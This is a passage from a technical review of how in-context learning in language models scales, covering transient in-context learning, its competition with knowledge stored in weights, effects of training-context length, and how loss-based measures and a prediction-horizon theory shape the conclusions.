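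A flat score wouldn't show that a model had stopped changing how it uses context, either. Olsson and colleagues warned that the loss at the 50th token keeps falling during training, so the model may need new mechanisms to achieve the same gain from a lower starting point.

In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observed such a late change in OLMo-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Their prompts define made-up word endings for "big", "small", "one" and "many", show three of the four possible combinations, and ask for the fourth. A model can copy the ending from the most similar example, which gives the wrong answer, or combine the two definitions it needs. The researchers blocked the model's attention to different parts of the prompt to find which part most influenced its answer.

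Early in training, the similar example had the most influence. The word that specified the missing combination became more influential between 336 and 630 billion tokens, after around a hundred times as many tokens as the phase change in Anthropic's models. Accuracy rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model began to write the right form without a list of options at about 3.6 trillion. Size alone didn't determine which models learned to do this. Among the finished models that Yang and colleagues tested, one with 12 billion parameters still favored copying, while one with 1.7 billion favored the right answer. Very few tokens in ordinary text depend on combining two definitions in this way, so the change could easily fail to show up in the average loss at the 50th and 500th tokens.

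## The case that learning from context competes with knowledge stored in the weights

A model can often predict a token from either the context or its weights. If a passage says that Canberra is the capital of Australia and later asks for the capital, the model can copy the answer from the passage or recall it from training. On the third view of how in-context learning scales, these two routes can replace each other, so increasing one kind of scale may shift the balance between them instead of improving both.

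Few people would dispute the weak version of this claim, that a model gains less from a passage stating a country's capital if its weights already store that fact. Such a model could still use a passage containing new information. The strong version is that a model which comes to rely on either its weights or its context gets worse at using the other. Testing it requires questions that only one of the two can answer.

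### In-context learning that fades

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) built such questions from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. They trained small transformers to predict the label of an image that followed eight labelled images. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, and each character kept the same label throughout training. The model could therefore find a matching image in the context and copy its label, or memorise which label belongs to which character.

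Two further tests distinguished between these strategies. In the test of in-context learning, the context showed two characters with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, so memorised labels did not help. In the test of in-weights learning, the context left out the character being tested, so the model could not copy its label.

Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million training steps. In-context learning rose, peaked and then disappeared, while accuracy on the test of knowledge stored in the weights slowly increased. The training loss fell throughout, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the disappearance. An earlier study with the same set-up had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, and in-context learning had looked permanent.

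Making the models deeper had no consistent effect on the fading. When the models were wider, carrying more numbers at each position, in-context learning peaked higher and declined more slowly. Extra width might just have made the models better at in-context learning, so the researchers also trained models on data that only one of the strategies could solve. Width consistently helped with memorising but not with in-context learning. They concluded that the strategies had probably been competing for space inside the model and that width eased the competition.

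In-context learning also faded more slowly when the training data contained more characters to memorise. It lasted longer when a few characters were common and most were rare, as words are in natural language, but it never appeared when this imbalance was extreme. Singh and colleagues suggest that these properties of language may explain why nobody had reported fading in large language models. L2 regularization, which penalises large weights, seemed to prevent the fading altogether, but the models then memorised little or nothing.

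### Two strategies that share a circuit

A follow-up, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), reproduced the fading in a two-layer transformer without MLPs, which made its internal changes easier to see. The experiment used 12,800 characters, with two labelled images in each context.

One of their tests swapped the labels. Suppose that character X always had the label 24 in training and Y always had 25, but the context pairs X with 25 and Y with 24. A model that relies on the context will answer 25 for X, and one that relies on its weights will answer 24. Early in training the model relied on the context, but by the end it always gave the memorised label.

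The final strategy still relied on the context, however. When the correct label was missing from the context, the model did barely better than chance. When the label was there but paired with the wrong image, the model chose it over the other label 98.7 per cent of the time. In this hybrid strategy, which the paper calls "context-constrained in-weights learning", the model used its weights to work out which label went with the character and then copied that label from the context.

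The hybrid reused much of the induction circuit. As in-context learning faded, the first-layer heads that had passed information about the previous token to the induction heads began attending to the current token instead, while the second layer hardly changed. Putting the second layer from the end of training into earlier checkpoints barely changed their behavior, except in those from the very start of training.

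This sharing also helped in-context learning to appear. A model trained on data that only in-context learning could solve got stuck for a long time, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer from a model that had already settled on the hybrid. So the strategy that eventually displaced in-context learning had first made it easier to learn. The researchers call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

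A small mathematical model reproduces the pattern. In simplified notation, its loss is

loss = (E₁ + μ) × E₂ + α × |a|² × |d|².

E₁ is the error of the in-context strategy, which depends on three sets of numbers, a, b and c. E₂ is the error of the hybrid, which depends on d, b and c. The strategies share b and c, so learning one helps with learning the other. The last term penalises having both a and d, which represents competition for the first layer. The researchers made d eight times as long as a, so the hybrid takes longer to learn. In-context learning therefore comes first, but it can't bring the loss all the way down as long as μ is above zero. The hybrid can, so d keeps growing and the competition term pushes a back to zero.

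If μ is zero, in-context learning is just as good in the long run, and it should last because it is faster to learn. To test this, Singh and colleagues made the matching image in the context identical to the query image, instead of a different drawing of the same character. In-context learning then persisted in the two-layer model. It also showed no sign of declining in the 12-layer model from the 2023 experiments, though in-context learning fades so slowly in that model that it had not fully disappeared even in the ordinary run used for comparison.

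The competition therefore depends on how well copying eventually works. Ordinary text often repeats names and other strings exactly, which is some reason to expect basic copying to last in language models. Changing the architecture might also help. *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* (2026) proposes encoding the context and the question in separate spaces so that they interfere less.

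### Fading without competing circuits

In-context learning can also fade in models without induction heads. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports fading in several settings, including a one-layer transformer that never forms them.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) offers an explanation that involves no competition. In its task, each context gives several input-output examples that follow a hidden linear rule, and the model must predict the next output. The training data use only a limited set of rules, 16 in one experiment. A model can estimate the rule from the examples, which works for any rule, or it can pick the training rule that best fits the examples. The second method fails on new rules, but it gives the lowest possible error on the training rules, so a model that keeps reducing its training loss should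 end up using it.

Kernel regression is a simpler learning algorithm that works with fixed features, so it can't develop circuits. In one study, as the number of training examples grew, it first learned the average of the 16 training rules, then came close to the general method, and finally memorised the rules. The analysis shows that the general method is approximately the memorised one without its more complicated terms. On this account, in-context learning is a stage a model passes through because it has not yet fitted its training data closely enough.

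Turnbull and Simon also tested transformers, which can develop circuits. They removed the statistical detail that memorising depends on from the training rules, without changing the number of rules. This substantially delayed memorisation, as their theory predicts. The result shows that fading alone is not evidence of competition between circuits, though it doesn't rule out such competition in other tasks.

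### Whether language models show the same fading

All of these models trained repeatedly on a small set of characters or rules. The standard set in the 2023 experiments had 32,000 images, so over 50 million steps each image must have served as the question more than 1,500 times on average. Language models see most of their text only a few times, and that text contains far more than they could be expected to memorise. If in-context learning fades only when a model can nearly memorise its training data, language models may be far from that point.

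Most evidence from the pretraining of language models is against such competition. Few-shot accuracy in the Pythia models kept rising after induction heads appeared, and OLMo-2-7B learned to combine two definitions from its context only after more than a trillion tokens. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2024) did find that recognising a familiar task from examples competed with learning a new one from them during the training of Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and MiniCPM-2B. Both abilities use context, so this result doesn't show stored knowledge replacing in-context learning.

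The closest parallel comes after pretraining. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2025) reports that during instruction fine-tuning, the further training that teaches a language model to follow requests, models' reliance on context rose at first and then fell, so they sometimes ignored a passage that contradicted the knowledge stored in their weights. *Training In-Context and In-Weights Mixtures Via Contrastive Context Sampling* likewise reports that fine-tuning on a single task often erodes in-context learning. Putting examples in the training contexts doesn't always prevent this. Models lost the ability when the examples were chosen at random, and merely learned to copy labels when given only very similar examples. Fine-tuning data is usually much narrower than pretraining data, so the kind of fading seen in the small models is more likely to occur during fine-tuning.

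### Longer contexts and weaker stored knowledge

In the Omniglot experiments, longer training weakened in-context learning. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, describe the opposite shift, in which longer training contexts make a model rely more on its context and store less knowledge in its weights. They reason that a model has less need to memorise a fact if the fact is usually in its context during training.

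The models had 20 million, 55 million, 259 million and 750 million parameters. They were trained on Project Gutenberg books of at least 65,536 tokens, so a longer context contained more of the same book rather than unrelated documents. Each run processed 10 billion tokens in 9,537 steps, making four passes over 2.5 billion tokens of text. The context length ranged from 512 to 32,768 tokens. Each batch held about 1.05 million tokens at every context length, so the number of sequences per batch fell from about 2,000 at the shortest length to 32 at the longest.

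The finished models were then evaluated on three groups of tests with no extra context. Accuracy peaked at a training context of about 2,048 tokens on closed-book multiple-choice questions, which come without a supporting document, and on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Loss on ordinary text was lowest at about 8,192 tokens. Results got worse beyond these lengths at all four model sizes, and the 259-million-parameter model showed the same pattern with two other ways of encoding position.

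The runs used different amounts of computation, because attention requires more of it over longer sequences. The 259-million-parameter model needed 28 hours of GPU time with the shortest context and 83 with the longest. But this difference can't easily explain the decline, since the models that did worse had used more computation. With equal computation, they would have seen less text and would probably have done even worse.

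The shortness of the tests is a bigger problem. The multiple-choice questions averaged 65 tokens and the SuperGLUE items 135. As with Kaplan and colleagues' 8-token models, the length of the training sequences affects how much of the training is on predicting from a short context. The first 65 positions account for about 3 per cent of the loss terms in a 2,048-token sequence, but only 0.2 per cent in a 32,768-token one. A model trained on the longer sequences could therefore do badly on short questions even if its weights held just as much knowledge.

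Uzunoglu and colleagues provide some evidence for this explanation themselves. The best training context was longer for tests with longer items:

| Test | Average length in tokens | Best training context |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 28 | 512 |
| Closed-book questions | 65 | 2,048 |
| LAMBADA | 88 | 2,048 |
| SuperGLUE | 135 | 2,048 |
| WikiSPAN | 504 | 8,192 |

If the models differed only in how much knowledge their weights held, there would be no obvious reason for the best training context length to track the length of the test. None of these tests includes a long document, either, so they can't show whether training on long sequences made the models better at using one.

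The paper also compares much larger released models, with up to 32 billion parameters. Microsoft's Phi-3 models with a context of 128,000 tokens did significantly worse than the 4,000-token versions in 11 of 12 comparisons, and OLMo 3 models showed a similar difference in 9 of 11. But the long-context versions had also had additional training, so context length was not the only difference.

### Fine-tuning with useful documents

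A fine-tuning experiment in the same paper avoids the problem of length. Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on questions about health, economics, law and psychology. Every training question came with eight documents, of which zero, four or eight were from the same field as the question. They then tested the models with documents that supported the right answer, documents that supported a wrong one, and no documents.

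Models whose training documents were more relevant did better when the test documents were correct, but they did worse when tested without documents and were more easily misled by incorrect ones. Every model was trained with the same number of documents, so their relevance must have caused these differences. This is the paper's best evidence that useful context can replace stored knowledge, though it comes from fine-tuning on a narrow set of questions, not pretraining.

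Other work links the MLPs mainly to stored facts and the attention heads to the use of context. Training with relevant documents directed relatively more of the updates to the attention heads, and a longer context during pretraining had the same effect. In smaller Qwen3 models, fine-tuning only the MLPs gave better accuracy without documents, while fine-tuning only the attention heads gave better accuracy with correct documents but made the models easier to mislead.

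A short proof explains why a shift like this is possible. Let I_k(ρ) be the smallest amount of information about a task that the weights must hold for a model with a context of k tokens to keep its average error at or below ρ. For any longer context m,

I_m(ρ) ≤ I_k(ρ).

The model with the longer context can ignore the extra tokens and do exactly what the model with the shorter context does, so it never needs more information in its weights. It may need less if the extra tokens contain some of that information. The proof is about how much information a model needs, and doesn't show whether training will produce a model that stores less.

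In experiments with very small models, learning from context didn't always compete with knowledge stored in the weights. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models on four artificial tasks, varying the number of examples in the context. On tasks with binary numbers and strings of letters, models trained with more examples in the context depended more on those examples being correct. This didn't happen on digit-by-digit arithmetic, and on a simple cipher only the longest context made a difference. The researchers think the dependence develops when using the examples is easier to learn than the rule itself.

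### Whether the best context length depends on the amount of data

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, explain the decline at long contexts without any competition between context and weights. Like the formula given earlier, theirs splits the loss into a floor and an excess. They argue that the excess grows with the context even as the floor falls, because there are more possible patterns to learn and the training data cover them less well. They write the excess as

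excess = constant + A(n) / D^α(n),

where n is the context length and D the amount of training data. The exponent α gets smaller as n grows, so additional data reduce the excess more slowly when the context is long.

Suppose doubling the context lowers the floor from 3.00 to 2.97 nats. With a small training set, the excess might grow from 0.50 to 0.56 nats, which would raise the total loss from 3.50 to 3.53. With more data, the excess might grow only from 0.30 to 0.31, and the total would fall from 3.30 to 3.28.

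To test this, Shi and colleagues trained a six-layer version of GPT-2 with various context lengths on 200 million to 750 million tokens of web text. Each amount of data had a best context length, beyond which the loss increased, and this length grew with the amount of data. Similarly, on several tasks from RULER, a test of long-context abilities, most of the finished Qwen3 models they tested did best when they could see only part of the relevant text. *Oblivionis*, a presentation of the same work by Shi, Ma and colleagues, adds that the extra text hurt larger models less.

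On this account, the peaks at 2,048 and 8,192 tokens may be due more to training on a collection of 2.5 billion tokens than to long contexts in general. That would fit with the results for Xiong and colleagues' Llama 2 models, which had trained on far more text and whose loss kept falling up to 32,768 tokens. Training on several times as much text from the same kind of books would be a good test, but Uzunoglu and colleagues used only one amount. They call the two explanations complementary, which seems reasonable. The amount of data could account for much of the pretraining result, but it doesn't explain why fine-tuning with relevant documents had a different effect from fine-tuning with the same number of irrelevant ones.

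### Starting with short contexts

Long contexts were still a disadvantage in a larger experiment with more data. In *SkyLadder*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, about three passes over 30 billion tokens of web text. With the number of tokens fixed, models trained on shorter contexts generally did better on standard tests and had a lower loss when it was measured over 512 tokens, even when the long sequences were made of unrelated documents joined at random. Such sequences contain little that could replace stored knowledge, so an abundance of useful information is unlikely to be the main cause. The tests were also short, so models trained on long contexts may again have done worse partly because they lacked practice with short ones.

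Zhu and colleagues then tried lengthening the context gradually during training, from a very short start. Compared with using the full length throughout, this raised the average score of a model with a billion parameters and a final context of 32,768 tokens from 50.7 to 54.3 per cent on standard tests and from 9.7 to 13.5 per cent on long-context tests. A model with 3 billion parameters and a final context of 8,192 tokens also improved on both. The long-context gains were less consistent in other runs, and one model with a billion parameters lost a point. A model that switched abruptly, training with 4,000 tokens of context for 97 billion tokens and then with 32,000 for the last 3 billion, scored only 2.7 per cent on the long-context tests.

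Changing the order of training improved both knowledge in the weights and skill with long contexts, so the two are not in a fixed trade-off. Raising the final context from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens still lowered the standard score, by 1.8 points when the length was constant and by 0.9 points when it grew gradually.

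## How the choice of measure changes the answer

Larger models learn more from their context on the first of the three views, but on the second, all models learn about the same amount once an early stage of training is over. The same pair of loss curves can support both findings, even though they seem to conflict.

### Four measures of the same two models

Two hypothetical models process the same text. The small model's loss falls from 3.4 nats at the 50th token to 3.0 at the 500th, and the large model's falls from 2.4 to 2.0. The table gives four measures of how much each model gained from the 450 tokens in between. The third measure assumes a loss floor of 1.5 nats at both positions.

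| Measure | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in loss | 0.4 nats | 0.4 nats |
| Fall as a share of the loss at the 50th token | 12% | 17% |
| Fall as a share of the loss above the floor | 21% | 44% |
| Probability of the true token, 500th against 50th | 1.49 times | 1.49 times |

The first measure, the in-context learning score, is the number of nats by which the extra context lowers the loss. The last row expresses the same quantity as a ratio of probabilities. A fall of 0.4 nats always multiplies the geometric mean probability of the true token by e^0.4, or about 1.49, so choosing between these two measures never changes the answer.

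The second measure is the share of its loss at the 50th token that a model went on to remove. It is suitable if, as Olsson and colleagues suggest, a better model has harder predictions left to improve. The third is the share of the removable loss that the model removed. This is probably closest to what people mean by using context efficiently, and it gives the large model its biggest lead.

Perplexity, another common unit, reverses the ranking. It is e raised to the power of the loss. It falls from 30.0 to 20.1 for the small model and from 11.0 to 7.4 for the large one, so the small model appears to gain more when the gain is measured as a difference in perplexity.

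### A floor that nobody observes

The third measure is only as reliable as the floor we assume. With a floor of 1.0 nats, the two models remove 17 and 29 per cent of the removable loss. With a floor of 1.9 nats, they remove 27 and 80 per cent. The second measure is the third with a floor of zero, which is certainly too low.

The true floor also falls as the context grows, which can erase the difference. Suppose the floor is 1.9 nats at the 50th token and 1.5 at the 500th. The large model is then 0.5 nats above the floor at both positions and the small model 1.5 nats above it, so neither gets closer to the best possible prediction. If the floor instead fell from 2.0 to 1.5, both models would end up further above it, even though their losses had improved.

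Cagnetta and colleagues point out that the floor can't practically be found by counting how often each token follows each context, because the number of contexts grows exponentially with their length and reliable counts would take an impossible amount of text. A trained model's loss gives only an upper bound on the floor. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, the team estimated the floor by trying values 0.01 nats apart and keeping the one that, once subtracted from the loss, left the best fit to a power law in the amount of training data. Their models had enough data to use only a few tens of tokens of context, so this work provides little evidence about the floor at the 500th token.

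### Where the measurement starts

All four measures start at the 50th token, when a large model may already have most of its advantage. Some invented losses for earlier tokens show what this leaves out:

| Token | Small model | Large model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 10th | 4.3 | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| 50th | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 500th | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

From the 1st token to the 500th, the large model's loss falls by 5.5 nats and the small model's by 4.5. If we start from the 10th token instead, the drops are 1.4 and 1.3 nats, and from the 50th they are equal. Real curves can have a similar shape. In the fits that Kaplan and colleagues published, loss falls by 5.3 nats in the largest model and 3.0 in the smallest between the 1st and 500th tokens, but by almost the same amount in both after the 50th.

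If every model has the same loss at the first token, the total fall in loss from there depends only on the final loss, so this measure ranks models exactly as their final loss does. A better model then counts as a better in-context learner by definition. Starting at the 50th token removes much of the early gain that comes from stored knowledge, but it also removes anything the model learned from the first 50 tokens.

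Some newer models, such as the one in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), are trained with no loss on the first token of each new document. A measure that starts at that token would test them on something they were never trained to predict.

Comparing the loss at any single pair of positions can be misleading. Kapl and colleagues tested a "grown" model, which starts training with four layers and gains more when the researchers duplicate some of them. It had a higher in-context learning score than the ordinary model, but its loss was also higher until about the 1,000th token, and lower only after that. They therefore also plot the early and late losses separately, and average each over 21 neighbouring positions so that the result doesn't depend on one unusual position.

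### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison of two models' curves uses the same test text, tokenizer, document boundaries, number of training tokens and training context.

The test text should be the same at every position as well as for every model. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) plots loss by token on 5,000 sequences from a mathematics benchmark. Only 100 of them reach the 800th token, so the end of the curve describes the longest 2 per cent. If long texts are harder than short ones, average loss can rise with position even if it rises in no individual text. In the smallest model, with 34 million parameters, the loss did rise all the way to the 645th token, which the paper attributes to a limited ability to use long contexts. Every model was tested on the same texts, so the changing mix alone can't explain why most of the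 others improved with position, but it may have changed the slope of all the curves. Kapl and colleagues avoid the problem by using 10,000 documents that are all long enough to fill the context, and running the model on each one separately.

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, so it affects both the loss and how much text comes before a given token position. If one tokenizer averages four characters per token and another five, the 500th token comes about 2,000 characters into the text with the first and 2,500 with the second. A model using the second tokenizer also has to predict more text with each token.

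The models of three sizes in Kapl and colleagues' experiments also differ in vocabulary, context length and training data. The 3-billion-parameter models had a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and a context of 4,096, while the models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters had a vocabulary of 49,152 and a context of 2,048. The largest models also trained on different data and on fewer tokens, 100 billion compared with 210 billion and 419 billion for the smaller sizes. The researchers use the three sizes to check that their findings about architecture hold under varied conditions, which is reasonable, but these runs can't isolate the effect of size.

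Uzunoglu and colleagues found that changing the training context can raise or lower the loss on the same text. Such changes can also distort trends over time. For this reason, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which estimates how quickly the methods behind language models have improved, treats context length as a complication. It roughly estimates, based partly on the Llama 2 fits, that longer contexts may have lowered loss by a few per cent a year. A forecaster who overlooked this could easily credit the improvement to larger models.

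### Unrelated documents in one sequence

Developers usually join training documents end to end, with a marker between them, and cut the result into packed sequences of equal length. In the standard set-up, a token can attend to everything before it in the sequence, including the end of an unrelated document.

In a packed sequence, a token's position doesn't show how much useful context it has. Suppose the small model from the example reads sequences in which the 500th token is equally likely to be the 500th token of its document or the 50th token of a new one. If the unrelated text neither helps nor hurts, the average loss at that position is 3.2 nats, halfway between 3.0 and 3.4. If the 50th token always belongs to the first document, its loss is still 3.4, so the measured score is 0.2 nats, half the true value for the same model. Cutting text at fixed lengths may instead inflate the score.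 Many sequences then begin in the middle of a document, with tokens that depend on text the model can't see, and this may raise the early losses.

Packing also affects what a model learns. In *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on the same 150 billion tokens, with and without a mask that keeps attention inside each document, and tested them on separate documents. The mask lowered average perplexity from 9.17 to 8.41 in models with a context of 2,048 tokens, and from 9.07 to 8.08 in those with 8,192. These are differences in loss of roughly 0.09 and 0.12 nats, which are large compared with a score of 0.4. Packing similar documents together without a mask gave about 80 per cent of this improvement, so most of the harm seems to come from combining unrelated text.

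*Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (2024) found a much smaller effect. In a model with a context of about 2,000 tokens, a mask lowered perplexity only from 9.64 to 9.53, which is a drop in loss of about 0.01 nats. Because the estimates differ so much, nobody can correct older curves for packing by subtracting a standard amount.

An attention mask also changes what "training context" means. The Beam developers train on sequences of about 16,000 tokens but restrict attention to the current document and restart the position count at each document boundary. A model trained this way has 16,000 tokens of context only in documents at least that long.

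### What the two sides still disagree about

Using the same measure over the same positions removes most of the disagreement, because both groups' larger models get ahead early and their lead grows little after the 50th token. Whether that early lead counts as in-context learning depends on how the term is defined. It is also unclear whether equal drops in loss are equally impressive, because the lowest achievable loss is unknown.

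It is still unclear whether a larger model's loss falls by more nats beyond the 500th token. Olsson and colleagues found only slight differences between model sizes out to 8,192 tokens. The Llama 2 fits cover larger models and longer contexts, but their rising exponents don't show whether the drop in nats also grew. Both results could be right for the model sizes and context lengths they cover.

### An experiment that would settle it

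The unknown floor needn't prevent a direct test. When two models read the same text, the floor H_n is the same for both, so it cancels from the gap between their losses at position n:

G(n) = L_small(n) − L_large(n) = e_small(n) − e_large(n),

where e is each model's excess over the floor. In the invented example, G rises from 0 to 1.0 by the 50th token and then stays there. If real gaps also stay flat after the 50th token, larger models save no more nats from later context than small ones. If the gaps keep widening out to 32,000 tokens, larger models do save more. They could also narrow, as one might expect if large models had already stored much of what small ones pick up from the text.

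Researchers would need to train models of perhaps five sizes, from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, on the same documents in the same order. All would use the same tokenizer, batch size and training context of 32,768 tokens, with attention masked at document boundaries and plenty of documents long enough to fill the context. Olsson and colleagues came fairly close with their six large models, which shared the same training text, order, vocabulary and context of 8,192 tokens, but the two largest switched to bigger batches after about 2 billion tokens.

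Each model size would need several runs, because Kaplan and colleagues estimated that average loss varies between runs by about 0.05 nats, an eighth of the usual score. This variation would change the slope of G if it tilted the curve, but not if it only moved the whole curve up or down. The test set also has to be large. If losses on individual tokens have a standard deviation of 3 nats, an average over 10,000 documents at one position is uncertain by about 0.03 nats, so averaging over neighbouring positions would help here too.

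Even with perfect data, the 50th and 500th tokens of a document are different words, and the opening may be harder or easier to predict than the middle regardless of how much context the model has. A second test would therefore keep the target tokens the same and give each model the preceding 50, 500, 5,000 or 32,000 tokens, which would show directly how much the added text helped.

An average over all tokens could still hide a difference. If one token in 20 depends on distant text, and the larger model gains an extra 0.4 nats on those tokens, the average changes by only 0.02 nats. LongPPL, a variant of perplexity, counts only tokens that are sensitive to the long context. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025), it tracks performance on long-context tasks well, so researchers could report it alongside the full average.

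Finally, because larger models learn faster per token, researchers should train the smaller models for longer and save checkpoints of every model during training. If the gap widens at equal training but stops widening once the small models have caught up, then size only made the same learning happen sooner.

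## Why predictions late in a long context may gain more from scale

The measured loss curves of small and large models run almost parallel after the 50th token, but there is some reason to expect the gap between them to widen later in a long text. Patterns that link neighbouring words are strong and common, so a model can learn them from little data. For example, "of" nearly always follows "in spite", and the phrase appears many times in even a modest collection of text. A link between an injury in chapter one of a novel and a limp in chapter nine is much weaker, and few books share it. Once a model has learned most of the nearby patterns, its loss early in a text is close to the lowest it can reach. Most of what it can still learn depends on distant text, which helps only with predictions that have a lot of text before them.

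Cagnetta and colleagues turned this intuition into a formula for how much preceding text a model can effectively use, given the amount of text it was trained on.

### How far back a model can look

Take the words "doctor" and "patient", and count how often "patient" comes exactly n tokens after "doctor". If the two were unrelated, this would happen at a rate equal to the product of their separate frequencies. The difference between the actual rate and that product is the pair's correlation at distance n. Repeating the count for every pair in the vocabulary gives a table for each distance, and Cagnetta and colleagues use the table's largest singular value, which measures the strongest pattern in it, as the overall strength of correlation. It falls roughly as a power law:

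correlation at distance n ∝ n^−d.

A training set is a finite sample, so some pairs will look related by chance. As in an opinion poll, the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. With P training tokens, the noise is about P^−1/2. The theory assumes that a model can't start to use tokens at distance n until the correlation there rises above the noise. Setting the two equal gives the longest usable distance, n*, which the researchers call the prediction time horizon:

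n^−d = P^−1/2, so n* ∝ P^(1/(2d)).

Suppose the strongest correlation at a distance of 10 tokens is 0.001. The noise falls to that level with 1 million training tokens. If d is 0.88, the correlation at 20 tokens is 0.00054, and it takes about 3.4 million training tokens for the noise to fall that low.

The next step turns the horizon into a loss. The floor H_n falls towards its value for unlimited context, H_∞, with a gap that shrinks as n^−g. A model that can look back only n* tokens can't get below the floor for n* tokens, however much text it has in front of it. If it uses the text within its horizon almost perfectly, its loss will be close to that floor. Putting n* in place of n then gives

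L(P) − H_∞ ∝ P^(−g/(2d)).

(The paper writes β for d and γ for g, letters that other papers use for different quantities.)

This result holds only if the excess loss within the model's horizon shrinks at least as fast as P^(−g/(2d)). Otherwise, the average loss falls at the slower rate. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this to happen in shallow networks and in models that only count short phrases. For transformers, they estimated how fast the loss on predictions from up to 12 tokens of context approached its floor at each length as the training data grew. These losses all approached their floors faster than the formula's rate for the average loss, which supports the idea that early predictions get close to their floor first.

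### Predicted and measured slopes

The researchers tested the formula on TinyStories (simple machine-written stories) and WikiText (Wikipedia articles). They found d from counts of token pairs and g from how loss fell with position in models trained on the most text. The formula predicts the curve of loss against data, and they did not adjust either exponent to fit that curve.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
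|---|---|---|
| Correlation exponent, d | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Entropy exponent, g | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Predicted slope, g/(2d) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured slope, 5 smallest training sets | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured slope, 12 (TinyStories) or 8 (WikiText) sets | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Extra data needed to double the horizon | 3.4 times | 3.7 times |

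The measured slopes, given as 95 per cent intervals, agree well with the predicted ones. On TinyStories, however, the slope gets shallower as the fit includes larger training sets, and with 12 sets its interval only just overlaps the predicted range. The theory does predict that the curve will flatten when the horizon gets close to the longest context a model accepts.

The last row follows from the formula for the horizon, since doubling n* multiplies the data needed by 2^(2d). A horizon ten times as long needs 58 times as much data for TinyStories and 76 times as much for WikiText. Because d is uncertain, the factor for doubling the horizon on WikiText could be anywhere from 2.9 to 4.6.

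A second test is whether the learning curves for different positions line up when the data are rescaled by n^(2d) and the loss by n^g. They did in most of the models, but the curves of a Llama-style model trained on TinyStories lined up best with d between 0.6 and 0.7. With d at 0.65, the formula predicts a slope of 0.25, but this model's average loss fell at a rate compatible with 0.185. The researchers do not explain the mismatch.

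Another weakness is that the exponents were fitted to the whole loss, while the theory concerns only the loss above H_∞. This amounts to assuming that H_∞ is close to zero. As with the Llama 2 fits, a different constant would give different exponents. Subtracting a floor would also make the measured slope steeper, so the prediction might still hold, but the individual exponents shouldn't be treated as constants of English. On WikiText, the estimate of g uses only the first three positions because losses at later positions had not settled.

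### Which predictions gain from more data

An example shows what the theory implies for predictions at different positions. Suppose the floor at position n is 1.0 + 3.0 × n^−0.325 nats, which combines the TinyStories exponent with invented constants. Suppose also that a model matches this floor up to its horizon and gains nothing from text further back. Lengthening the horizon from 20 tokens to 80 then takes about 11 times as much training data, and changes the losses as follows:

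| Position | Loss with a 20-token horizon | Loss with an 80-token horizon | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.42 | 2.42 | 0 |
| 20 | 2.13 | 2.13 | 0 |
| 40 | 2.13 | 1.90 | 0.23 |
| 80 | 2.13 | 1.72 | 0.41 |
| 400 | 2.13 | 1.72 | 0.41 |

Late predictions gain more than early ones, up to a point. The prediction of the 400th token gains no more than that of the 80th, because neither model can use text more than 80 tokens back. Real curves bend gradually instead of flattening at a sharp cutoff, but the pattern should be similar.

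The same reasoning could explain why the in-context learning score might stop rising. While the horizon is shorter than 50 tokens, more data lowers the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens equally. As the horizon grows from 50 to 500 tokens, only the loss at the 500th token falls, so the score rises. Once the horizon passes 500 tokens, both losses are as low as they can get, and more data can't change the score.

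The timing fits less well. Lengthening the horizon from 50 tokens to 500 should take 58 to 76 times as much data, whereas Olsson and colleagues saw most of the score appear while the number of training tokens doubled. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Olsson and colleagues followed single training runs, while Cagnetta and colleagues trained a separate model on each amount of data. Copying may also be an exception to the theory. An induction head can in principle copy from any distance, so a model that has formed one may not need to learn each distance separately.

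The theory leaves out parameters, so Cagnetta and colleagues tuned a model for each training set, usually making 8 to 20 passes over the text, and checked whether a larger one would do better. On WikiText they used models with up to 600 million parameters. A model too small for its data might well have a shorter horizon than the data allow. If so, adding parameters would also help late predictions most.

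The experiments covered horizons of only a few tens of tokens, far less than the contexts of current models. If 100 million tokens of text like WikiText give a horizon of 30 tokens, then by the formula a horizon of 30,000 tokens would need about 44 trillion. That is a conceivable size for a large modern training set, but the calculation extrapolates the formula to a horizon a thousand times longer. On WikiText, correlations follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and a different one after that, and the value of d describes only the first.

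### The information that two parts of a text share

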